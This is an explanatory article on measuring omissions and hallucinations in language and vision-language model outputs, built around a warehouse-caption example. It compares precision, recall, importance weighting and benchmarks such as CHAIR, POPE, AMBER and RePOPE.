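# Omission and hallucination in the outputs of language and vision-language models: how each is measured

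## What counts as an omission and what counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the source does not support. The source may be a document, known fact or, for vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input, an image. An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the task calls for, but that the output leaves out. For example, if a hospital report mentions only a penicillin allergy, a summary that adds a second allergy contains a hallucination, and one that doesn't mention the penicillin allergy contains an omission.

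Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search engines, quantify these errors. Precision is the share of the output's statements that are correct. Recall, which some papers call coverage, is the share of the required facts that the output states.

In an invented example, annotators have listed eight objects in a photograph of a warehouse aisle: a forklift, a pallet, a shelving unit, a cardboard box, a ladder, a traffic cone, a fire extinguisher, and a person half hidden behind the pallet. Caption A reads "A forklift stands next to a pallet in front of a shelving unit", and all three objects are in the photograph. Caption B names eight objects. Six are in the photograph, including the person, but the other two, a handcart and a wall clock, are not. Caption B would still be more useful to someone about to drive the forklift, because it mentions the person.

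### Unsupported, contradicted and false statements

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the standard definition of hallucination is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Content is unfaithful if the source contradicts it, as when a caption puts the person on top of the pallet, or if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, as when a caption adds that the person has just started a shift.

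An unsupported statement can be true and still count as a hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark every span in one-sentence news summaries that the article did not support. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor, which misuses material from the article (an "intrinsic" hallucination). Another summary renamed the candidate Nigel, a name that appears nowhere in the article (an "extrinsic" hallucination). A third correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, as did the journalist's own summary, but the year was not in the article, so it counts as a hallucination under their definition. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but this figure may not apply to current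 models, because the systems date from 2020 or earlier and those with the most pretraining already had the highest share of true additions.

Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, studied summaries of basketball games that systems write from tables of statistics. They checked each statement against the real world rather than against the table. Suppose the table records only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, and the summary says the game was in Memphis. That is an error if summaries must be faithful to the data, but by the real-world standard it is an error only if the game took place elsewhere.

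Even when people have a written reference, they disagree about what it supports. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, ran a competition for hallucination detectors and defined a hallucination as output that a reader cannot infer from the reference. By this definition, "my tie is blue" is not a hallucination if the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky". Five annotators judged each of 4,000 outputs and split on 29–32% of them. One disagreement was over whether "cigarette" means any smokable substance or only tobacco.

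### Whether an omission is a kind of hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether an omission is a type of hallucination, which affects published numbers. *HAD* (2025), which presents language models for detecting hallucinations, lists "information omission" as one type of hallucination. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides the object hallucinations of vision-language models into omissions and fabrications. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, classifies omissions, along with grammatical slips, as "non-hallucination error". *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a paper on mental-health chatbots, scores hallucinations and omissions on separate scales from 1 to 10.

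*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) reviews 64 human evaluations, from 2019 to 2024, of hallucination in generated text. The evaluations' definitions differ in what the output is compared with, whether a statement must contradict the source or merely lack support, and how many types of error annotators distinguish. For 11 papers, the reviewers could not work out which source the annotators had checked against. One evaluation of clinical safety told annotators to look for "missing or incorrect information". A hallucination rate from one paper may therefore include missing facts while a rate from another excludes them, so comparing the two is of little use.

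The terms are clearer when "hallucination" refers only to commission errors, which add or alter content, and "omission" refers to errors that leave content out.

### Why an omission needs a reference set

An evaluator can look for hallucinations by checking statements in the output against the source. Finding omissions requires a list of what the output should have included, called the reference set, because nothing in the output corresponds to an omission.

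Caption A leaves out five of the eight objects on the annotators' list. It would leave out seventeen if the annotators had listed twenty, including the ceiling lights and the labels on the boxes, and none if the user had only asked which vehicle is in the picture. The list can also distort precision. If the wall clock in caption B does hang in a dark corner and the annotators overlooked it, a program that checks the caption against their list will wrongly count the clock as a hallucination.

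In simple tasks, the input supplies the list of facts the text should include. Thomson and colleagues give the example of the E2E challenge, in which systems describe a restaurant from a small number of attributes. An omission in that task is an attribute the text leaves out. This definition doesn't work for longer and freer texts, because a 300-word report cannot convey a thousand data points and there are many correct ways to describe a basketball game. Thomson and colleagues therefore treat the choice of facts as a separate quality, content selection, and exclude it from accuracy.

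Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, also accept that nobody can fix a definite set of facts that an answer must contain. They choose a collection of texts and assume that it contains all the key information. A language model splits the texts into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and scores each fact for its relevance to the question. The method discards facts that score below a threshold, and the answer's score is the share of the remaining facts that it covers. The same answer can therefore score differently under a different threshold.

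The chatbot study uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, without a reference list. The judge's prompt supplies only the user's message and the reply. A score of 1 means "no omission", and a score of 4 or 5 means that the reply covers the main points but leaves out important aspects. The judge decides which aspects are important, so it still uses a reference set in some sense, but no one can inspect that set, and two judges may use different ones.

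### Precision, recall and F1 for the two captions

Once the reference set exists, the arithmetic is short.

- precision = correct statements in the output ÷ all statements in the output
- recall = reference facts that the output states ÷ all facts in the reference set
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In a caption, each named object counts as one statement. CHAIR, a common score for image descriptions, is the share of named objects that are not in the image.

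Caption A names three objects, all real, so its precision is 3/3 = 1.0. It covers three of the eight objects on the list, so its recall is 3/8 = 0.375. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.55, which is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average of 0.69. Caption B names eight objects, six of them real, and covers six of the eight on the list, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

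Caption A ranks first by precision, but caption B ranks first by recall and F1. None of the three metrics accounts for which objects a caption covers, which is a problem. For example, caption C is caption B with the traffic cone in place of the person, and it has the same precision, recall and F1 as B.

Importance weighting deals with this by counting some facts for more than others:

- weighted recall = total weight of the reference facts that the output states ÷ total weight of all reference facts

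Give the person a weight of 5 and every other object a weight of 1, so that the eight objects weigh 12 in total.

| Caption | Real objects / objects named | Precision | Recall | F1 | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 3 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| B, with the person | 6 / 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| C, without the person | 6 / 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

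Captions B and C now have different scores. The size of the gap depends on the weight, and the photograph gives no reason to set the weight at 5. With a weight of 10, B rises to 0.88 and C falls to 0.35.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply the weighted formula to long answers. An LLM judge rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how far it helps to answer the question) and from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic). They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them with adjustable coefficients:

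- importance = α × relevance + β × salience

Neither rating measures harm. The person behind the pallet is a safety-critical fact, meaning a fact whose omission could lead a reader or a downstream system to cause or permit serious harm. But if the request is "describe this picture", a judge could reasonably find the forklift more central than a half-hidden person. Someone who knows what the description is for would have to set the weights for safety.

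### How to game each measure

A model can most reliably get high precision by describing almost nothing. For example, the caption "There is a shelving unit" has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.125.

Recall has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't penalize hallucinated objects. A caption that lists 100 things one might find in a warehouse, including all eight that are actually there, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.08. F1 is low for both captions, at 0.22 for the earlier one and 0.15 for this one.

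Precision, recall and F1 do not detect copying. If the task is to summarise a document and the output repeats it word for word, the output contains every reference fact and the source supports every sentence. All three scores are then 1.0, even though the text is useless as a summary. Detecting the problem requires a limit on length or a penalty for facts that the task did not call for.

Making more claims can raise recall and lower precision even when no one is trying to game the scores. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and counted how many claims each model made per fact in the reference set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of the six, 44.4% against 42.6% for GPT-4o mini, but the lowest precision, 28.6% against 38.6%. The other models did not show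 this pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led on both measures for biographies, so length alone does not determine either score.

In those results, precision means support from the documents that the evaluators retrieved, so a true claim counts against a model if those documents don't contain it. The reported average F1 can also differ from the F1 calculated from mean precision and mean recall. For Gemini, that calculation gives 34.8%, but the paper reports 30.4%. A gap like this arises when evaluators compute F1 for each answer and then average the scores, because an answer that does badly on either measure gets a low F1 however well it does on the other.

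### Compression, abstention and refusal

The definition of omission covers only facts that the task calls for. A one-sentence summary of a ten-page report has to drop nearly everything, and dropping facts that don't belong in one sentence is compression rather than omission. The reference set for such a summary should leave those facts out too. An evaluator who scores short summaries against a list of every fact in the source will report omissions that no reader would complain about.

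Abstention is an explicit statement that the model cannot answer, such as "I do not know" or "the image is too dark to tell". If the source does not contain the answer, abstention is correct and omits nothing. If the source does contain it, the output leaves out a required fact, and recall falls as much as if the model had said nothing. Abstention is still more useful to the reader than silence. A driver who reads "I cannot see what is behind the pallet" will get out and look, but one who reads caption A won't know there is anything to look for.

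In a refusal, the model declines the task, for instance because its developer has restricted the subject, which reveals little about whether the model could have supplied the fact. Precision is undefined (0/0) for both abstentions and refusals because they contain no factual claims. Evaluators must decide whether to count it as 1, count it as 0 or exclude the output from the average. If they count it as 1, a model that never answers gets a perfect score. It is safer to report abstentions and refusals as separate rates.

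### Hard cases

Suppose a picture shows an ambulance and the caption says "vehicle". The caption is true, so it contains no hallucination. Whether it covers the ambulance depends on the matching rule. Dejl and colleagues count a fact as covered only if some statement in the answer entails it, meaning that the statement could not be true if the fact were false. "There is an ambulance" entails "there is a vehicle" but not the reverse, so under their rule the caption omits the ambulance. A looser rule that accepts any related word would give the caption full credit, even though it doesn't tell the reader that the vehicle is an ambulance.

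Dropping a "not" from a statement counts as a hallucination, even though a word is missing, because the error is classified by the resulting claim and not by the number of words left out. If the source report states that a scan does not show a fracture and the output states that it does, the source contradicts the output. The output also fails to state the true finding, so the error lowers recall as well as precision. Even the speech-recognition scheme, which otherwise excludes omissions from hallucination, covers this case because it counts significant changes of meaning as hallucinations.

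If the report says "possibly a fracture" and the summary says "a fracture", the summary claims more than the source supports, which is a hallucination. The summary also omits the doubt, but recall may not register this omission. In strict logic, "there is a fracture" entails "there is possibly a fracture", so an entailment test can mark the original finding as covered. The doubt counts as missing only if the reference set lists it as a separate fact, such as "the radiologist was not certain".

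An account can mislead the reader even when every statement in it is true. Thomson and colleagues describe a game summary that listed the points scored by Memphis Grizzlies players and then said that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. They call this a context error and count it as an error of accuracy, although the sentence is literally correct. Caption A misleads in a similar way if its reader takes it as a full account of the aisle and concludes that nobody is there. Checking each statement separately would reveal no error, so the natural place to record the failure is recall, with a heavy weight on the missing person, because that omission causes the false belief. If the caption had said that the aisle was clear, the same mistake would have been a hallucination.

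### Three points of failure

A caption may omit the person for any of three reasons. The model may not have detected the person, perhaps because the figure is small or dark. It may have detected the person but left them out of the text. Or it may have described the person too vaguely to act on, such as "an obstruction behind the pallet".

Si and colleagues argue that models fail to report objects they have captured more often than people assume. In their main example, a person in a photograph holds a spoon, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model from 2023, answers "no" when asked whether the image contains one. The researchers found that the model's attention, the weights that govern how much each region of the image contributes to the answer, was concentrated on the spoon. They conclude that the model had captured the object but assigned too little confidence to the evidence.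 The usual explanation is that the spoon is too small for the part of the model that processes the image.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Attention in the right place shows where the model drew information from, but not that it recognised a spoon. In the paper's follow-up experiment, artificially strengthening attention to the regions that already had the most made the model answer "yes" more often, whether or not the object was in the picture. The spoon case makes the second point of failure plausible for this model but does not establish how often it occurs.

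How a missed object shows up in a model's output also depends on the form of the test. POPE, a benchmark that Si and colleagues use, consists of yes-or-no questions about objects in images. A model that misses a spoon has to answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one. That answer is literally a false statement, but evaluators score it as a missed object. In a free description, the same model might not mention the spoon at all.

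An evaluator can try to separate the first two failures by asking the model, after it writes the caption, whether anyone is standing behind the pallet. A correct "yes" suggests that the model had the information and left it out. But a model that says "yes" to most questions will also pass, so the evaluator should ask the same question about similar pictures with nobody in them as a control. Vague reports need a different check. A matching rule that accepts "an obstruction" for "a person" will hide them, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how specific a mention must be for a forklift driver to use it.

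## Measuring objects in image descriptions with CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Most tests of image descriptions count objects, because people can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a bench. The best-known tests are CHAIR (2018), which counts hallucinated objects in captions; POPE (2023), which consists of yes-or-no questions about objects; and AMBER (2023), which uses both approaches. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) finds that no single measure of faithfulness has become standard and that researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE scores alongside older caption scores. Of the three tests, only AMBER measures how many objects a description leaves out, and its overall score does not include that measure.

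### How CHAIR counts objects

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). The scores in use at the time compared a caption only with human-written captions for the same image. One of them, CIDEr, rises with the overlap in wording. For a photograph without a bench, one system's caption, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while another system's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54.

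CHAIR uses COCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects from 80 everyday classes. Computing CHAIR takes three steps.

1. A program lists the COCO objects in the caption. It turns plurals into singulars and looks up synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It also recognises two-word names, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
2. The program lists the objects in the image. This list combines the labels of the outlined objects with any COCO objects that appear in the human captions.
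3. Any object on the first list that is missing from the second counts as a hallucination.

Both sources in the second step are necessary. The outlines alone would make some correct captions look wrong, because COCO has a class for dining tables but none for coffee tables, which people also call tables. The human captions alone would do the same, because people rarely mention everything in a picture.

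CHAIR has two versions, one per object and one per caption (the "s" stands for sentence):

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Lower is better for both CHAIRi and CHAIRs. The caption with the bench mentions three objects, one of them hallucinated, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1. CHAIRi equals 1 minus precision.

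Neither CHAIR formula counts omitted objects. If an image contains ten objects, a caption that correctly names only one scores 0 on both, and so does a caption that correctly names all ten. Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately left out omissions because they saw captions as summaries.

CHAIR also misses any object outside its fixed list of 80 COCO classes, which includes people and clocks but not forklifts, pallets or shelving units. In the warehouse example, CHAIR would find no objects in caption A. In caption B it would find only the person and the wall clock, which gives a CHAIRi of 50% although six of the caption's eight objects are real. *OVFact* (2025), which proposes a measure without a fixed vocabulary, points out that a model can improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects or only objects outside the 80 classes.

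Matching words without their context also causes errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an empty park and a caption that calls it a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It would miss a caption that described two people when the image showed only one, because it checks only whether the object class is present.

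### Results for the captioning systems of 2018

On the standard COCO test images, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across systems. Those systems predate today's vision-language models, so the range is mainly of historical interest. The system with the lowest rate, Neural Baby Talk, built its sentences around the output of an object detector.

Rohrbach and colleagues also trained five systems in two ways. The usual method teaches a system to reproduce human captions word by word, while the alternative rewards it for captions with a high CIDEr score. For a system called TopDown, the alternative raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share rose for three of the five systems, stayed at 17.7% for one and fell from 15.4% to 14.4% for another.

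They tentatively suggest that CIDEr penalises hallucinated objects too little, so a system can gain more from a likely phrase than it loses from a wrong object. This fits later evidence from *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which tested caption scores on FOIL, a set of captions with planted errors. CIDEr did about 10 points worse than a newer score that also uses the image.

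### The effect of caption length

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) ran CHAIR on five vision-language models with two similar prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | CHAIRs, "short caption" | Average words | CHAIRs, "brief description" | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
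| LLaVA | 32.7% | 64.3 | 62.7% | 90.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% | 35.8 | 76.8% | 98.5 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0% | 11.6 | 36.2% | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% | 24.7 | 31.5% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% | 8.5 | 3.4% | 7.5 |

The second prompt led four of the models to write more, and their rates nearly doubled or rose even further. LLaVA had the highest rate under the first prompt, but mPLUG-Owl had the highest under the second.

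CHAIRs rises with caption length partly because longer captions mention more objects, even if the error rate per object stays the same. If each object in a caption has a probability p of being hallucinated, independently of the others, then a caption with n objects contains at least one hallucination with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that is 14% for three objects and 40% for ten.

LLaVA's error rate per object, CHAIRi, also rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, which suggests that the extra objects in its longer captions were less reliable than the first few. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that hallucinated objects tend to appear in the middle and later parts of a description. Length is only part of the explanation, since under the second prompt MiniGPT-4 wrote longer captions than LLaVA but its CHAIRs score was half as high.

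InstructBLIP has the best scores, but its captions are about 8 words long under both prompts, which leaves room for two or three objects. Li and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP hallucinates less because its training texts were relatively short. They may be right, but their table doesn't report recall, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from naming fewer objects.

Some later papers report the missing figures. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) gives average caption length, object recall and F1 alongside the two CHAIR scores. It calculates recall over 500 images by dividing the total number of object classes that the captions recover by the number in the reference lists. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) used CHAIR data in a similar way and found that methods for reducing hallucination often lower recall.

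### POPE's yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on caption length, so POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of captions. They chose 500 COCO images with more than three annotated objects each and wrote six questions per image. Three are about objects in the image and three are about absent objects, so the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

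POPE has three versions of 3,000 questions each. They share the questions about present objects and differ in how the absent ones are chosen:

- random: any COCO objects that are not in the image
- popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often occur together with the objects in the image

For an image of a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, the adversarial version would probably include a question about a mouse. Li and colleagues chose the popular and adversarial objects because, on average, roughly half of the objects that a model hallucinated in an image's caption were among the ten most common objects in COCO.

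In POPE, precision and recall apply to the answer "yes":

- precision = correct "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers
- recall = correct "yes" answers ÷ all questions about present objects

A model that answers "yes" to all 3,000 questions is correct on 1,500 of them. Its precision is 1,500/3,000 = 50% and its recall is 1,500/1,500 = 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%. A model that tosses a coin would have an F1 of about 50%, so always answering "yes" scores almost 17 points higher without using the image.

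One of the five models, MultiModal-GPT, behaved in exactly this way, saying "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. mPLUG-Owl came close in the random version, where it said "yes" to 96% of the 3,000 questions and "no" to only about 113. Its precision was 51.7%, its recall 99.5% and its F1 68.1%. The nearly perfect recall reveals very little about what the model can see. Li and colleagues use F1 as their main measure but report the share of "yes" answers beside it, so readers can see the problem.

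InstructBLIP gave more balanced answers and did best. Its precision fell from 85.1% on the random version to 67.7% on the adversarial version, while its recall stayed at about 93%. Recall hardly changes for any model, because the questions about present objects are the same in every version.

Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. They tried four wordings of each prompt on LLaVA and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points for POPE's F1, against 3.2 points for CHAIRi. LLaVA is a poor choice for this comparison because it answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version of POPE. Its F1 therefore could not move far from 66.7%, and all four scores lie between 66.7% and 68.7%. A model with a more even mix of answers would have given better evidence.

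*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) added questions about colour, material and shape. On the random version, InstructBLIP answered 86% of the object questions correctly but only 72% of the attribute questions. The tendency to answer "yes" also depended on the type of question, since the three models tested answered "no" to most questions about attributes.

### Recognising an object and mentioning it

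POPE's recall measures whether a model confirms an object when asked about it, not whether the model mentions the object in a description. High POPE recall would help the forklift driver who reads caption A only if the driver thought to ask about a person.

InstructBLIP answered "yes" for about 93% of the present objects in every version of POPE, but its captions for similar images were only about 8 words long, too short to name many objects. Li and colleagues compared the model's answers with its captions. It answered "yes" for all 664 objects mentioned in its captions, and none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no" appeared in a caption. The answers were therefore consistent with the captions, but this check does not count the objects that the model recognised and never mentioned.

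The published numbers suggest that the captions left out many objects that InstructBLIP could confirm when asked. In the random version of POPE, it correctly confirmed about 1,409 present objects. If the captions in the check described the same 500 images, they mentioned fewer than half of those objects. The paper does not specify which images the check used, so this is only a rough indication.

### AMBER and its coverage score

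Wang and colleagues built AMBER from 1,004 images and annotated 337 kinds of object, including background such as carpets and floors. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program then extracts the nouns from its description, drops words such as "picture" and "distance" that are not on AMBER's object list, and compares the rest with the annotations for that image:

- CHAIR = 1 − (named objects that are in the image ÷ all named objects)
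- Cover = named objects that are in the image ÷ all annotated objects in the image

Cover is recall measured against the annotators' list. Wang and colleagues write that a good response should keep hallucination low without giving up much coverage. When they cut the models' descriptions off at different lengths, coverage and the share of descriptions with a hallucination both tended to rise with length.

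AMBER also has a yes-or-no part, with questions about objects, their attributes and whether two objects touch. The overall score combines the F1 from this part with CHAIR:

- AMBER Score = ½ × (100 − CHAIR + F1), with all values in percent

Cover does not appear in the formula. These are the original results, in order of AMBER Score:

| Model | CHAIR | Descriptions with a hallucination | Cover | Yes/no F1 | AMBER Score |
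|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 30.7 | 67.1 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 23.6 | 49.4 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 38.2 | 52.2 | 81.7 | 86.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6 | 39.9 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 23.6 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 32.7 | 60.6 |
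| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 76.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 48.7 |

Qwen-VL has the lowest Cover of the nine models but the second-highest AMBER Score. MiniGPT-4 has the second-highest Cover and ranks seventh. If the score were a plain average of 100 − CHAIR, F1 and Cover, Qwen-VL would still rank second, but its lead over InstructBLIP would shrink from 3.2 points to 1.2, and CogVLM would move from sixth to fourth. For these nine models, leaving Cover out changes the gaps more than the order, but a model's Cover could fall to almost nothing without affecting its score.

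GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than Qwen-VL did, although a smaller share of the objects it named were wrong. This is probably because GPT-4V named many more objects per image, which gave each description more chances to include a wrong one. It still left out about a third of the annotated objects. Cover gives every object the same weight, so omitting a carpet lowers the score as much as omitting a person.

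The original AMBER Score formula is still in use. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) describes Cover as object recall but defines the score using only CHAIR and F1.

CHAIR values from AMBER and COCO are not comparable because the two benchmarks use different images and calculate the score differently. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER averages the scores of individual images, while the original CHAIR pools all mentions. Suppose one description names two objects, one of them hallucinated, and another names eight real ones. Pooling gives 1/10 = 10%, but averaging 50% and 0% gives 25%. According to *Image Tokens Matter* (2025), a third benchmark, Object HalBench, calculates the per-caption rate by dividing by the number of responses that mention at least one COCO object, while the original CHAIR divides by the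 number of all captions.

### The opposite meaning of recall in AMBER's questions

Recall in the yes-or-no part of AMBER is nearly the reverse of recall in POPE. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the share of questions with the correct answer "no" to which the model answers "no". *Image Tokens Matter* describes it as the share of actual hallucinations that the model correctly identifies.

A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% on POPE and 0% on AMBER. mPLUG-Owl, which answers "yes" to nearly everything, has a recall of 99.5% on POPE's random version and 10.5% on AMBER. Cover, on which mPLUG-Owl scores 50.1%, is a third kind of recall and the only one of the three that measures what a model mentions without being asked about a particular object. Anyone comparing "recall" across these benchmarks needs to check which of the three a paper reports.

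AMBER's 4,924 questions about the existence of objects cannot reveal missed objects, because the correct answer to every one is "no". A model that always says "no" would get a perfect score on this part even if it could not see the image.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked POPE's answer key. Two people looked at all 500 images again and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. They found the following problems:

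| Answer in POPE | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "no" | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar-looking object, such as a scooter that COCO's annotators labelled as a motorcycle or parsley they labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels mostly come from objects that are hard to see, such as people in the background or behind glass. A model that correctly answered "yes" for those people would have been scored as hallucinating. Ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

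Correcting the labels lowers the share of present objects that the model Ovis2-8B fails to confirm from 14% (210 of 1,500) to 5% (about 64 of 1,180). Most of its misses under the original labels were objects that were absent or whose presence was debatable.

The ranking also changes, because wrong "yes" labels raise the scores of models that often answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and ranked first of 17 models by average F1, but it ranks tenth with the corrected labels. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to 44% and rose from twelfth to second. Errors in the original labels would therefore have led a reader to prefer the smaller of these two models from the same family.

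CHAIR uses the same COCO annotations and probably has related errors. If a scooter were labelled as a motorcycle, CHAIR would not count a caption's mention of a motorcycle as a hallucination, and a recall score would penalise a caption that didn't mention one. The human captions in CHAIR's reference list may add some of the people the annotators missed, but they can't remove a wrong label.

Some later papers use the corrected key. *Mask What Matters* (2026) applies it to the COCO questions in an expanded version of POPE, which has 27,000 questions from three image collections. The key doesn't cover the other two collections. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a model should examine an image more closely, graded the same answers with both keys. Of the answers the method accepted after a single view, 234 were wrong under POPE's original key. The corrected key reverses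 the label for 137 of these and drops 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors.

POPE can no longer separate good models very well. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, many models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions about present objects and more than 90% of those about absent ones. Correcting the labels does little to fix this. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder benchmarks such as DASH-B, which has the same format as POPE but uses absent objects that models are more likely to report as present.

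### Benchmarks of detailed description

Several newer benchmarks do measure what a description leaves out. They start from longer descriptions and cover more than objects.

CompreCap has 560 images. According to *RICO* (2025), its annotators divided each one into regions and recorded the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Its scores include coverage of the annotated objects. *CycleCap* (2026), which uses CompreCap to test a training method, also describes two other benchmarks, CAPability and CapsBench. CAPability covers different aspects of an image, including the number and colour of objects, the scene, the camera angle and any written text. CapsBench asks yes-or-no questions about the image, as POPE does, but puts them to a language model that is given only the caption. If the caption doesn't mention the person behind the pallet, the language model has no basis for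 saying that someone is there, so an omission can lower the score.

CAPTURE extracts the objects, attributes and relations from a model's caption and from a reference caption and compares the two sets. *SC-Captioner* (2025) refines CAPTURE and reports precision and recall separately for objects and for attributes. CAPTURE ignored which object an attribute belonged to, so a red car in the caption could wrongly match a red door in the reference. *SC-Captioner* corrects this by matching attributes only between the same or similar objects. THRONE, which *OVFact* discusses as a successor to CHAIR, uses a language model instead of word matching to read the caption. It measures both precision and recall but still needs a predefined list of objects.

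All these benchmarks still depend on a reference set. In CAPTURE and its refinement, this set contains only what the reference caption mentions, so a model can leave out anything else without lowering its score.

### Scores of current models

The developers of the leading commercial models do not seem to publish results on CHAIR, POPE or AMBER. Academic papers often test old models, partly to allow comparison with earlier work. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, all from 2023.

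*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports the most recent figures that include recall. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, compared small models trained on its curated data with models trained on the uncurated version and with Qwen3.5, an open model that writes out long reasoning. The paper measures recall on CAPability as the share of captions that mention a given object in the image. It measures precision on DetailCaps, a set of images with detailed reference captions. An LLM judge splits each caption into claims, and the caption passes if the references support at least 70% of the claims that can be checked against them.

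| Model | Object recall (CAPability) | Captions that pass on precision (DetailCaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Curated data, 2 billion | 67.2% | 90.1% |
| Uncurated data, 2 billion | 66.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 80.5% | 93.2% |
| Curated data, 4 billion | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Uncurated data, 4 billion | 68.1% | 87.4% |

Qwen3.5 has the highest recall at both sizes, and the models trained on curated data have the highest precision, so which model looks best depends on the measure. The larger Qwen3.5 has much higher precision than the smaller one but almost the same recall. In about one caption in five, it still leaves out the object that CAPability checks for.

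These results need some caution. DatologyAI sells the kind of curation it tests, and models with 2 to 4 billion parameters may behave differently from the largest ones. The DetailCaps judge is also not given the image. It compares each caption with three reference captions, so it can count a real object as a hallucination if all three leave it out. This puts models that describe more at a disadvantage.

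## Lower hallucination scores obtained by saying less

A method can lower a model's hallucination score by making the model better at recognizing what is in an image, or by making it name fewer objects, which leaves fewer chances to be wrong. In the warehouse example, a method that turns caption B into caption A removes the handcart and the wall clock, which are not in the image, but also the person, who is. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "risk suppression" for methods that reduce unsupported claims by making a model commit to less.

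A model's hallucination rate can fall because it recognizes objects better or because it leaves out objects it might get wrong, and the rate alone does not show which. Measuring recall helps, but a drop in recall does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving objects out. Tests on small open models suggest that several well-known methods owe much of their improvement to naming fewer objects, while a few others lower hallucination and keep recall about the same.

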